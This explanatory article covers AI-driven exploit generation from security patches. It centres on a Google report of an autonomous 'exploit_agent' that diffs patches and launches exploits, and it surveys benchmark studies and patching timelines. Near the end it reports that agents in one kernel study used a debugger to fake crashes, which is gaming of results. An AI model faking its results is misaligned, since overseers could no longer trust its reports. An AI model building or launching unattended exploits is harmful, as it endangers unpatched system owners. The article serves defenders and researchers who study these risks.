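# AI-built exploits from security patches: Google's November 2026 findings and what they mean for patching

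## Patches, exploits and the time between them

Software makers keep fixing their programs after release. Many of the fixes are for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on a company's server. A patch is a change the maker releases to remove a vulnerability. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of one.

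A patch protects only the machines that receive it, and attackers can study it as soon as it is public. This risk drew wide attention in November 2026 with the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hacking groups. The report's central finding, as summarised in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), is that a system called exploit_agent compares widely used programs before and after each patch, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, with nobody directing the steps. Comparing two versions of a program, which specialists call patch diffing, is an old technique that worked for years without AI.

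A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a patch; the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but remains on systems where the patch hasn't been installed. The same vulnerability can be a zero-day first and an n-day later. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, as a zero-day, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

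Microsoft's October 2026 release fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). Only one of them, a Windows flaw, was the headline zero-day. Anyone who put off installing the release still had all the vulnerabilities that affected their machines, and these were now n-days.

### What attackers learn from a patch

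Suppose a toy program greets visitors by name and stores each name in a stretch of memory with room for 20 characters. Its maker releases a patch without publishing an explanation.

| Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|
| Read the visitor's name | Read the visitor's name |
| | If the name is longer than 20 characters, stop with an error |
| Copy the name into the 20-character space | Copy the name into the 20-character space |
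| Print the greeting | Print the greeting |

Anyone who has both versions can find the one new line and work out the flaw from it. The old program copied names of any length, so a long name would spill into the memory next to the space meant for it. The new line shows where this happens and what causes it. Installing the patch fixes the problem, but customers who wait are still running the old version, and attackers now know what is missing from it.

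That is not yet an exploit. An overlong name might only crash the toy program, and in real software an attacker also has to find a way to get bad input to the faulty line. But the search now covers only a few instructions instead of the whole program. Errata Security, a security firm that took patches apart a couple of times a month, pointed out in its 2008 blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* that software makers change as little as they can when they fix a bug, which makes the change easier to find.

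The maker has no good way to avoid this, because attackers can get any patch that is released to everyone. Some customers also can't install it immediately. CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), an essay on AI and patching, explains that when large organisations delay an update, it is usually to test whether it will break systems that depend on the software.

### The events on the clock

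Five events matter for any one vulnerability and machine: someone finds the flaw, the maker releases a patch, someone finishes a working exploit, attacks begin, and the machine's owner installs the patch. Their order varies, although attacks can't begin without an exploit and the owner can't install a patch before it is released. The exploit may come before the patch or long after it, and for many flaws nobody ever writes an exploit.

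Patch-to-exploit time runs from the patch's release to the first working exploit. Outsiders can seldom observe it because attackers do not announce when they have finished an exploit, so researchers estimate it by building exploits themselves. Time-to-exploit runs from the patch or disclosure to the first *observed* attack. Threat-intelligence firms can measure it, and it is negative for zero-days because the attack comes before the patch or disclosure.

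Negative values make the average time-to-exploit easy to misread. Help Net Security reported that GTIG measured a mean of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026*, Google Cloud's annual report on intrusions, estimates −7 days for the latest year. The mean can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. If attackers exploited three zero-days 15 days before their patches and two n-days five days after theirs, the mean would be −7 days, even though everyone who could have worked from a patch took five days.

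The same average can therefore fall for different reasons. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* covered an earlier drop, from 32 days to five in 2023, in figures from Google's incident-response unit Mandiant. The average fell partly because zero-days outnumbered n-days by 97 to 41 among the 138 exploited vulnerabilities Mandiant studied, and partly because attackers were exploiting n-days sooner. An organisation can respond to the second trend by installing patches faster, but not to the first.

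The exposure window is the measure that belongs to a particular machine. It is the time during which a working exploit exists and that machine is still unpatched:

exposure window = installation time − exploit time, or zero if the owner installs the patch first.

(Older writing uses "window" in nearly the opposite sense. The "patch window" in Internet Storm Center's *The Patch Window is Gone* is the time between a patch and an exploit, which defenders want to be long.)

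Some invented cases show how the formula behaves. Day 0 is the day of the patch's release.

| Exploit ready | Patch installed | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 2 | None |
| Day 10 | Day 14 | 4 days |
| One hour after release | Day 2 | Almost 2 days |
| One hour after release | Day 14 | Almost 14 days |
| 7 days before release | At release | 7 days |
| 7 days before release | Day 14 | 21 days |

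If an exploit takes ten days to build, an owner can test the patch for a week, install it and never be exposed. If the exploit takes an hour, the same owner is exposed for almost the whole week. An owner who installs on day 2 goes from no exposure to almost two days of it, and one who installs on day 14 goes from four days to almost 14. Both are worse off, but the prompt owner is still exposed for only about a seventh as long as the slow one.

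Faster patching cannot fully close the window for zero-days. In the last two rows, the exploit exists a week before the patch, so even instant installation leaves a window of seven days. Installing the patch immediately is still worthwhile because it removes the other 14 days, and the SharePoint case shows that new groups may join the attacks once a patch is out. But it cannot prevent or undo intrusions that happen before the patch exists, and an attacker who has already got in may well stay after the owner closes the flaw. The number of exploited zero-days is rising. Otto reported that Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

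The formula measures only time, so a machine with a 14-day window may escape compromise while another is compromised in the first hour. A machine's owner also rarely knows when the exploit was ready. The first observed attack comes later than that, because the attacker had to finish the exploit before using it and may have used it for a while before anyone noticed. The cautious approach is to start counting when the patch is released.

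### Patch comparison before language models

All of what follows is history, from 2003 to 2008, and the speeds in it are not today's.

In 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows machines using a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. The group that discovered the flaw, Last Stage of Delirium, thought it so serious that they broke with the custom of the time and refused to publish any details. The details could still be worked out from the patch, and defenders had good reason to do so. According to the Errata Security post, its writer's team was building filters for a product that blocks network attacks and needed to know what to block. They compared the patched and unpatched code, wrote their own test exploit and derived the filter from it.

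The work needed skill. Rebuilding a program moves its code around even where the logic is unchanged, so a naive comparison shows many meaningless differences. Tools could match the two versions by their logic, but it took an experienced person to pick out the change that mattered. That person then had to work out what input would reach the changed code, get it past any earlier checks, turn the resulting fault into something useful to an attacker, and adapt the result to different versions of the target. Still, by 2008 many security companies did this regularly, as did criminal groups in China and Eastern Europe. The Errata Security writer thought it likely that someone had a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch. This was a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement, but it means that a one-day patch-to-exploit time was already a reasonable assumption 18 years before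 exploit_agent.

Microsoft had meanwhile made its releases predictable. Until 2003 it shipped each patch when it was ready, and customers struggled to keep up. The company moved to a weekly and then a monthly schedule, according to Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023), and settled on the second Tuesday of the month. Administrators and attackers could both plan for that day, and people in the industry began to call the next day "Exploit Wednesday".

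An attack that appears the day after Patch Tuesday was not necessarily built from the patches, although the name "Exploit Wednesday" suggests it was. *Are Patches Leading to Exploits?* (Leffall, 2007) described a malicious Word document that came to light the day after Microsoft's October patches, the second such coincidence in two months. But when Symantec tried the document on various combinations of Word versions and patches, it crashed Word every time except in Office 2007. If patched copies crashed too, the document may have used a zero-day, a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Attackers who have a zero-day also have a reason to strike on a Wednesday, since the next regular patch is at least four weeks away. Timing alone therefore doesn't show whether an attack was built from a patch or used a zero-day.

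Microsoft still releases patches monthly, but each release now contains far more fixes. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, listed 570 fixes in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, and attributed the growth to AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Schneier sees this as AI helping defenders more than attackers. The larger releases also leave customers exposed to more n-days whenever they fall behind on patching.

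The first public demonstration that a computer could do part of the attacker's work came in 2008. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, started from the reasoning of the toy program: if a patch adds a check, then an input that fails the check is probably an exploit for the old version. They wrote P for the old program, P′ for the patched one and φ for a test that labels a run of the program safe or unsafe. The task was to find an input x for which

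φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

An existing comparison tool found the checks the patch had added. The researchers' own software then produced a logical formula for the conditions an input must meet to reach a check and fail it, and a solver looked for an input that satisfied the formula. Finally, the researchers ran the old program on that input to see whether it misbehaved.

The researchers tried this on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each, though none of the three variants of their method worked on all five. With the fastest variant for each program, the total time ranged from 28 seconds to a little over six minutes. Those times cover only the check that mattered. A patch may add many checks, and the researchers assumed an attacker would have enough machines to try them all at once.

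The method worked only on flaws that a maker fixes by adding a missing check on input. If the maker of the toy program had enlarged the 20-character space instead, the patch would have contained no new check to work from, and the method would have found nothing. "Exploit" also had a broad meaning in the study. It covered any input that made the old program unsafe, including one that only crashed it.

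Errata Security's writer objected that the researchers had automated only one step of the work, usually the quickest. The objection is fair for most of the five programs. Three of the exploits at first only caused a crash, and the researchers had to launch the attack repeatedly to take control. A fourth froze the machine. But the fifth let them read files in protected folders on a web server, which is all an attacker could want from that flaw, so the writer went too far in saying that automatic generation "isn't possible".

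Brumley and colleagues were more worried about how patches are distributed. Earlier measurements had shown that about 24 hours passed before 80 per cent of the machines using Windows Update had checked for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch early and built an exploit within minutes could attack machines still waiting for it, including those whose owners would have installed it at once. The researchers considered disguising the changes in a patch, or speeding up delivery by letting machines pass patches to one another. They also proposed sending every patch encrypted and releasing the short key later, so that everyone could open it at the same time. But encryption would withhold a finished fix from people already under attack, and machines that were offline when the key was released would still get the fix late. Errata Security's writer expected disguising the changes to make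 patches slower and buggier, and thought attackers would soon write tools to get past it.

The 2008 software did not do the time-consuming part of the work. In the Errata Security writer's experience, the hardest job was crafting input that reached the faulty code. Turning the fault into control of the machine was easy about half the time, but otherwise could take a skilled person several days.

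## What Google found in November 2026

Whoever built exploit_agent wanted it to do the whole job unattended, including the parts that the 2008 software left to skilled people.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its finding on 16 November 2026 in a regular report on attackers' use of AI, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The report, credited to Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor, begins by noting that attackers increasingly run groups of AI agents instead of typing requests into a chatbot. An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out by itself, using the tools it is connected to.

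The report draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, GTIG's tracking of attackers and monitoring of Google's own platforms, according to Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026). The evidence for exploit_agent, however, came from a single server.

### How exploit_agent works

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, described the system's job, which comes down to five steps:

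1. Watch popular web applications, which are programs that run on a web server and that people use through a browser.
2. When the maker announces a patch, compare the code before and after it.
3. Infer from the difference which flaw the maker fixed.
4. Draft an exploit for that flaw.
5. Run the exploit, without waiting for anyone's approval.

Comparing the two versions is ordinary patch diffing, but the language models can also interpret the changes. Unlike the 2008 software, which could work only from added checks, a language model can work from other kinds of change and from any release notes that explain them.

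Choosing web applications also makes the work easier. According to Inside IT, the system compares source code, the text that programmers write. Many web applications are distributed as source code, so anyone can read the lines a patch changed. The analysts of the 2000s had to work backwards from machine code, because Windows patches are distributed in that form.

*Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an excerpt Google published shows exploit_agent examining the access controls of Spectra, an add-on for the website software WordPress. Access controls determine who may do what on a site, and a mistake in them can let an ordinary visitor act as an administrator. An attacker can exploit such a mistake without the slow work of turning a crash into control of the machine. The excerpt is not evidence that exploit_agent found a way in.

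Otto wrote more broadly that the system compares "widely used software", which could include Windows or a phone's operating system. Riley and other journalists referred to web applications, and none mentioned the system building an exploit from any other kind of patch. The finding is therefore most relevant to people who run websites and other web services.

Riley also reported that the comparison runs continuously. Even if exploit_agent took as long as a skilled person to write each exploit, it would start as soon as a patch came out, at night or on a holiday, and it could work on flaws that a skilled attacker might not think worth the time. Some owners have been safe mainly because nobody got round to attacking them, and a system like this weakens that protection.

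Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the operator had connected exploit_agent to several frontier models (the most capable available) and to others that ran locally. An AI company can close the account of a customer who uses its models for attacks, but it can't switch off a model that the attacker has already downloaded.

### The contents of the server

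Google found exploit_agent on a staging server, a machine that attackers use to prepare their operations. The server was accessible to outsiders and also held data stolen from victims and scripts for the later stages of a break-in. Some scripts explored a victim's network from the inside, some guessed passwords, and others installed webshells, small programs that an intruder leaves on a web server to send it commands later. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells, so the operator evidently expected to reach servers that others had already broken into.

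The victim data suggested that the operator was interested in French websites connected with media, entertainment and education. The stolen data doesn't establish that exploit_agent broke into any particular site, because an operator with password-guessing scripts could have obtained some or all of it without an exploit.

Google has even less evidence about the operator's identity. A configuration file contained comments in Russian. According to Markovic, they labelled a place for API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's AI model, "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Riley quotes an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". Otto's headline therefore referred to "Russian-speaking hackers", although Otto made clear in the article that Google had named no group or state.

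Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reported more cautiously that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both. The developer and operator could be different people, since attackers copy one another's tools and the comments stay in the copied code. Someone who writes in Russian also need not be Russian or work for Russia.

The comments contain two other clues, neither conclusive. The word "pilot" suggests that the operator was still testing the system. The phrase "the chat" may refer to a conversation with an AI coding assistant, in which case AI may have helped build exploit_agent as well as run it.

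Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with the system, as Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Press accounts also give no success rate or patch-to-exploit time. Without a success rate, it is hard to judge how dangerous exploit_agent was. A system that drafts a hundred exploits and gets one to work is a much smaller threat than one that gets 90 to work, yet both would fit Google's description. AI-written exploits often fail; most of the hundreds that appeared after two PHP patches in October did not work.

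### Was it the first fully automated attack?

In May 2026, six months before the November findings, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that attackers were already using AI on an industrial scale. One attacker had used it to help find a vulnerability and write the exploit, according to Information Age.

The September report described a more automated case, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of AI agents. ITPro reported that the attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and launch a large-scale campaign to steal login details in less than six hours. CyberInsider dated the intrusion to the second quarter of the year. Even so, GTIG said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to Riley.

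Two months later, in the sentence that Otto quoted, GTIG reported that it had identified attackers using AI tools to fully automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop".

News reports differed on how much of the attack AI had carried out. Otto wrote that Google's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack that AI ran "end-to-end", with no human involved "at any stage of the intrusion". Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age it was "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit, and using it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Inside IT described it most narrowly, as the first observed case of an AI system turning a patch into a working exploit by itself.

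| Stage of the attack | Inside IT | Google's sentence | Vanderlee | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Writing the exploit | Automated | Automated, by implication | Automated | Automated |
| Using the exploit to break in | Not part of the claim | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Exploring the network and stealing data | Not part of the claim | Not part of the claim | Not part of the claim | Automated |

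Vanderlee's version fits the evidence best. The server contained tools for use after a break-in, but journalists listed them as separate scripts and did not report that exploit_agent ran them. A person may have run them, in which case AI automated the break-in and a human took over afterward.

This matters to defenders because an intruder who has to explore a network by hand takes longer, so somebody may notice in time. But defenders can't count on this delay, because even though a person directed the PaperCut attacks of August 2026, AI agents also did much of the later work.

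People were also involved before the attack began, because somebody had to assemble exploit_agent, connect it to the models and supply the keys. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system was meant to start from a public patch and end in "an attempted break-in", with nobody directing it along the way. Vanderlee went further, describing the exploitation as a means of gaining access to organisations. Her statement is the best public evidence that some attempts succeeded.

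Vanderlee was right to qualify the word "first", because Google learned about exploit_agent from a server its operator had failed to protect. A more careful attacker could have run a similar system months earlier without Google finding out.

Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. On the day of the report it published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Google's Gemini models against automated attacks. Matthews reported that Google also declared, in a statement accompanying the report, that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". None of this casts doubt on what Google found on the server, which is quite specific, but one server with a system labelled "pilot" is little evidence for such a broad claim.

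### Why patched flaws suit AI tools

Riley reported that GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to point language models at n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because the source material for a patched flaw is finite. Finding a zero-day may require searching an entire program without knowing whether it contains a usable flaw. As Faisal pointed out, an attacker working on an n-day knows there is a flaw and has the code from before and after the patch, the release notes and perhaps published research. A language model can read all of this text.

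A patched flaw also gives an unattended system a way to tell whether it has succeeded. The system can check the 2008 researchers' condition, that the exploit works on the old version of the program and fails on the new one, without asking a person. A system searching for zero-days can't make this check because it has no patched version to compare against.

Attackers may keep using zero-days even if GTIG's argument is right. An n-day loses value each time an owner installs the patch, whereas a zero-day works against everyone until the maker finds out about it. AI may be making both easier to develop, and the number of exploited zero-days rose during 2026. GTIG's argument is about where attackers get the most for their effort, and one example of an n-day system is consistent with it but can't prove it.

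In a comment that Matthews quoted, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said that attackers mostly aren't using groundbreaking methods and are "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. If that is right, the familiar defences still work, and the difficulty is applying them quickly enough.

GTIG wrote that, for now, the tools "trade stealth for velocity". Agents that act without restrictions leave traces in network traffic and code, which makes them easier to detect, but only for organisations that look for such traces. GTIG expects the tools to become stealthier as the underlying models improve, so defenders should treat this weakness as temporary.

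### Signs of wider use

Exploit_agent was the only system GTIG singled out for turning patches into attacks without human involvement, but other attackers are using AI agents for parts of their work. Many rely on free tools for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Markovic reported that such tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics depending on how the target responds.

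GTIG saw an attacker use one of these tools, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another attacker customised a tool called PentAGI and used it from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert that attackers had been using a third tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. GTIG also found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage.

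In the CAIRN and PentAGI cases, agents took over particular steps, such as scanning, in operations that people were apparently still running. The cases show that attackers are willing to use agents against real targets, but not how many attackers have a system that watches for patches.

More attackers will probably use these frameworks. According to Otto, GTIG considers it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using them because they are easy to adopt, extend with new exploits and run on a large scale. Costello expects the greatest change among smaller criminal groups, which can now use AI for work that once required a specialist. Well-resourced state groups already have specialists, and Costello thinks they keep an advantage in long, carefully targeted operations.

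### Where "in minutes" comes from

Many readers will have seen a more alarming version of the finding. *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered the report for TechRadar on 22 November. Its title for online sharing was "Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes", though the headline on the article itself included no time.

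The closest thing to a source for this from Google is a remark by Vanderlee, which Information Age had published three days earlier. She said agents now explore several lines of attack, deal with errors and "achieve objectives in seconds and minutes". An objective might be a stolen password or access to another machine. She was describing how quickly agents work during an attack, and did not mention the time since a patch came out.

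*AI hackers can now turn software patches into attacks* (Mark, 2026), a 17 November post on the Investment Watch Blog, had already made a similar claim, that attacks can go from a new patch to mass exploitation "in days, sometimes minutes". The post gave no example of an attack that had done so in minutes. The seven minutes it mentioned in the PaperCut attacks was the time one intruder needed to get from first access to full administrator rights over a network. Perhaps people mistook this figure, or others like it, for the time from patch to attack as the story spread. GTIG's own phrase, "intrusions occurring at machine speed", which appears in Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports*, is vague enough to encourage the confusion.

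An invented example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose exploit_agent takes nine hours after a patch's release to produce a working exploit, then 20 seconds to break into each website. The patch-to-exploit time would be nine hours, even though the agent achieves its objective in seconds. An owner who installed the patch within eight hours would never be exposed to that exploit, but someone who read only the TechRadar title might conclude that hurrying to patch was pointless.

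Faisal reported a different figure, attributing to Google's researchers an estimate that owners of internet-facing systems realistically have about a day to patch. The other press accounts don't include it. Even if the figure is Google's, it seems to be a guide to how fast defenders should act, and it can't replace a measurement of exploit_agent.

Nobody can calculate exploit_agent's speed from the accounts of Google's finding, because they include neither the time a particular patch came out nor the time the system first had a working exploit for it. A time in minutes is plausible for a simple flaw. The 2008 software did its part of the work within minutes on the computers of that time.

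## How fast AI turns a patch into an exploit

The claim that AI exploits patches "in minutes" may mean that someone can build an exploit that quickly in a test, that working exploit code is soon circulating, or that attacks on real systems have begun. Researchers have built exploits for simple flaws in minutes, but working code for one much-studied flaw took about 30 hours to reach the public. In a well-documented case from 2026, Google saw the first attackers within four days of disclosure.

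### Anand's 30 minutes

The best-known test result comes from one person working on one flaw. Himanshu Anand, a firewall security analyst at Cloudflare with more than a decade in the field, read about a set of security patches for React, a popular framework for building websites. With a language model's help, Anand turned one of them into an exploit in half an hour. The Decoder used that figure in its headline, *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

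The exploit caused a denial of service, so it could stop a website from responding. It didn't let Anand read data or run commands. Anand thought the flaw could allow more than this with further work, but didn't attempt it. The target was a test application on Anand's own computer, so there was no firewall to get past or unfamiliar configuration to work out. The model did most of the reading and writing while Anand directed it. React's makers had also published a post about the fixes, so the model didn't have to infer everything from the code.

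The 30 minutes are working time, counted from when Anand began reading, not from the patches' release. An attacker could have an exploit within 30 minutes of release only by starting immediately, which a system that watches for patches, such as exploit_agent, can do.

In March 2026, the makers of nginx, a widely used web server, released a fix for a flaw that the security firm Calif had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) reports that an AI tool defenders use to monitor public code changes detected the fix the same day. Without help, the tool produced a test that crashed the old version before any advisory had named the affected part of the program. Calif's timeline gives dates but no hours, so the time to detection can't be stated more precisely.

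Anand estimated that AI could turn a patch into an exploit in minutes for simple bugs and perhaps hours for complex ones. That is plausible, but individual successes can't show how often AI succeeds, because people seldom write up their failed attempts.

### Tests on larger samples

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from older models. The researchers tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 web software flaws known to be reproducible. They supplied a description of the flaw, a patch, or the full surrounding code to imitate different stages of disclosure. Using only public data, the models wrote a working proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it) in 8 to 34 per cent of cases.

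Nine months later the results were much better. In *PoCEvolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, the reusable pieces of code that programmers use to build websites and other software. They gave the model each patch, the programmer's note that came with it and the package's code, but no report describing the flaw. Their system tested each exploit and used the failures to improve the next attempt.

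| Model | Asked directly | Best result with the researchers' system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.9% | 85.3% |

The newer model, prompted directly, did better than the older model did as part of a more elaborate system. An attacker therefore gains more by waiting for a better model than by building such a system around an old one. The average cost ranged from 3 to 25 US cents per flaw attempted, including failures.

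These conditions favoured the models. The researchers started with 559 flaws, then removed duplicates and any flaw without an identifiable fix to the program's code. That left 190, of which 58 could only make a program hang. Some of the flaws are old (the paper's worked example dates from 2018), so published exploits for them may have been in the models' training data.

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on devices from phones to cloud servers, is a much harder target. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the patches for 100 kernel flaws, one at a time. The agent could experiment on a virtual machine running the unpatched kernel, but it could not search the internet. Using the model GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it crashed the unpatched kernel in 56 cases. Attempts, including failed ones, took an average of 19 minutes and cost about $4 each. Every successful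 attempt finished within 34 minutes.

The researchers also ran the agent on an older set of kernel flaws to compare it with a leading tool that searches for crashes by feeding the patched code large numbers of generated inputs. The agent took 17 minutes on average when it succeeded, while the older tool's makers had reported almost 12 hours for its successes.

The agent relied partly on the notes programmers wrote to explain each change. When Pu and colleagues removed them, its success rate fell from 56 to 39 per cent. The agent crashed the kernel for 29 per cent of flaws that appear only when two operations happen at the wrong moment, against 64 per cent of the rest. Its results also varied by chance, and repeated attempts raised the total to 64 of the 100 flaws.

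Every flaw in the sample came from a Google programme that rewards people for exploiting the Linux kernel, so somebody had already shown that each one was exploitable. The researchers left out 16 of the programme's 116 cases because the fix was missing from the main Linux code or the old kernel wouldn't start in their setup.

More importantly, an attempt counted as successful if it caused a crash. Attackers usually want control of the machine, and getting from a crash to control could take a skilled person several days in 2008. Kernel flaws like these are also mostly useful to someone who can already run programs on the machine, since they don't by themselves let a stranger in from the internet.

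### From a crash to control

Two studies from May 2026 tested that later part of the work. David Brumley, who had led the 2008 research on automatic exploit generation, co-wrote one of them, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). It tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The researchers gave each model the patch and a description of the flaw, and left V8's normal defences on. A model had 300 turns, each a round of thinking and one action. The researchers deliberately set no limit on time or money, so the results measure ability, not speed.

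The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 went on to run arbitrary code. It did so on one flaw, and only when used through OpenAI's own command-line tool. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public, ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws. The ability to exploit a well-defended browser component therefore existed in spring 2026, but few people had access to it.

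*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. It gave the models a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. The study therefore measures how well models turn a known flaw into control of a program, not how well they learn from patches. The models had up to two hours per flaw, and standard defences were switched off in the main experiment.

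Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 for 120, and GPT-5.5's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.4, for 54. Successful attempts took an average of 55 minutes for Mythos Preview and 50 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or roughly $260 per working exploit including failed attempts. Success rates fell substantially, though not to zero, when the researchers turned the defences on. The AI companies had also disabled the safeguards that normally make their models refuse such work, so an ordinary customer would probably have had less success.

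| Study | Flaws | What the model received | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 in web software | Description, patch or full code | A working proof of concept | 34% |
| Tran and colleagues | 190 in JavaScript packages | Patch and code | Triggering the flaw | 85% |
| Pu and colleagues | 100 in the Linux kernel | Patch and code | A crash | 56% |
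| Lee and Brumley | 41 in V8 | Patch, description and code | Running the attacker's code, defences on | 44% |
| Wang and colleagues | 898 of several kinds | Description, code and a triggering input | Running the attacker's code, defences off | 17% |

The percentages can't be compared directly. Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in the test with defences on, but only 21 per cent in the test with defences off. Defences make exploits harder, so they can't explain this gap. The two teams chose different flaws, and one supplied the patch while the other set a two-hour limit.

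The times are more useful. For a hard target, a model that succeeds seems to need about 15 minutes to get from the patch to a crash and an hour to get from the crash to control. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different flaws and different models. Web applications, which exploit_agent was watching, are more like the JavaScript packages than like a browser engine or a kernel, so an exploit in minutes is realistic there.

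In all these tests, the researchers did part of the attacker's job by picking out the patches that fixed security flaws and supplying a working copy of the vulnerable software. Real systems also have their own settings, add-ons and filters, any of which may break an exploit that worked in the laboratory. But better models have come out since, so success rates would probably be higher in late 2026.

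### A head start before the release

With open-source software, attackers may not have to wait for the official release, because anyone can read the code and programmers often add a fix to it before announcing the flaw. Tran and colleagues measured this gap for 26,803 entries in the CVE list, the public, numbered catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In 97.1 per cent of cases, the fix was public before the catalogue entry. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147.

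The sample covers only flaws with a fix on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are a small part of the catalogue. The software's maker may also have warned its users before the catalogue entry appeared. Still, the finding makes any measurement that starts at disclosure less reliable. A group that attacks four days after a typical disclosure in this sample could have been studying the fix for 22 days.

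Willison (2026) relayed an example from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. The maintainers had shared a security fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release to follow within a week or two. About ten minutes after they shared it, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for the kind of flaw under discussion.

This is the fastest reaction in any of the evidence, and it comes from outside the laboratory. But a probe only checks for a weakness, and Madhavapeddy did not report a break-in. Automated scanners also test websites for common flaws constantly, so some of the probes may have been unrelated to the fix. If the probes were a response to the fix, users were already at risk with no official update to install.

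### When exploit code circulates

One person with a working exploit can attack only a limited number of targets, but once the code is public, anyone can copy it, including people who could not have written it even with AI.

React2Shell, another flaw in React, is a good test of how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit, because so many people were trying. Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw privately in late November 2025, and React's makers released the patch on 3 December. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) reports that the first genuine public exploit began to circulate about 30 hours later.

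The patch had been unusually hard to read. *Red Herrings and AI Slop*, an account of the episode by the security company Miggo, describes a fix buried among unrelated changes. Miggo believes React's makers did this on purpose to gain time, a tactic much like one Brumley and colleagues had considered in 2008. If so, it gained them about a day. It also misled defenders. Miggo's researchers lost time on an obvious change that turned out to be irrelevant, and on published exploits that didn't match what they were seeing.

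The 30 hours are an upper limit on how long the work took, because someone may have had a working exploit earlier and kept it private, as attackers usually do.

Many more fake and broken exploits appeared in October 2026. On the 21st, patches came out for two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Otto reported that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, most of them broken and probably AI-generated. Within seconds, a language model can write code that looks like an exploit, and people can publish it without running it. Even agents that can test their work sometimes fake their results. In the kernel study, Pu and colleagues found four cases in which agents used a debugging tool to tamper with the kernel and produce fake crashes, and counted these cases as failures.

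The number of exploits in circulation and how quickly they appear are therefore poor measures of danger. The time until the first working exploit would be a better measure, but the PHP reports don't include it. Although most of the exploits failed, several may have worked, and an attacker needs only one.

Even broken exploits can do harm. A company that tests vulnerable servers with one may see nothing happen and conclude that the servers are safe. Another company may build a filter that blocks the broken exploit but lets a working one through.

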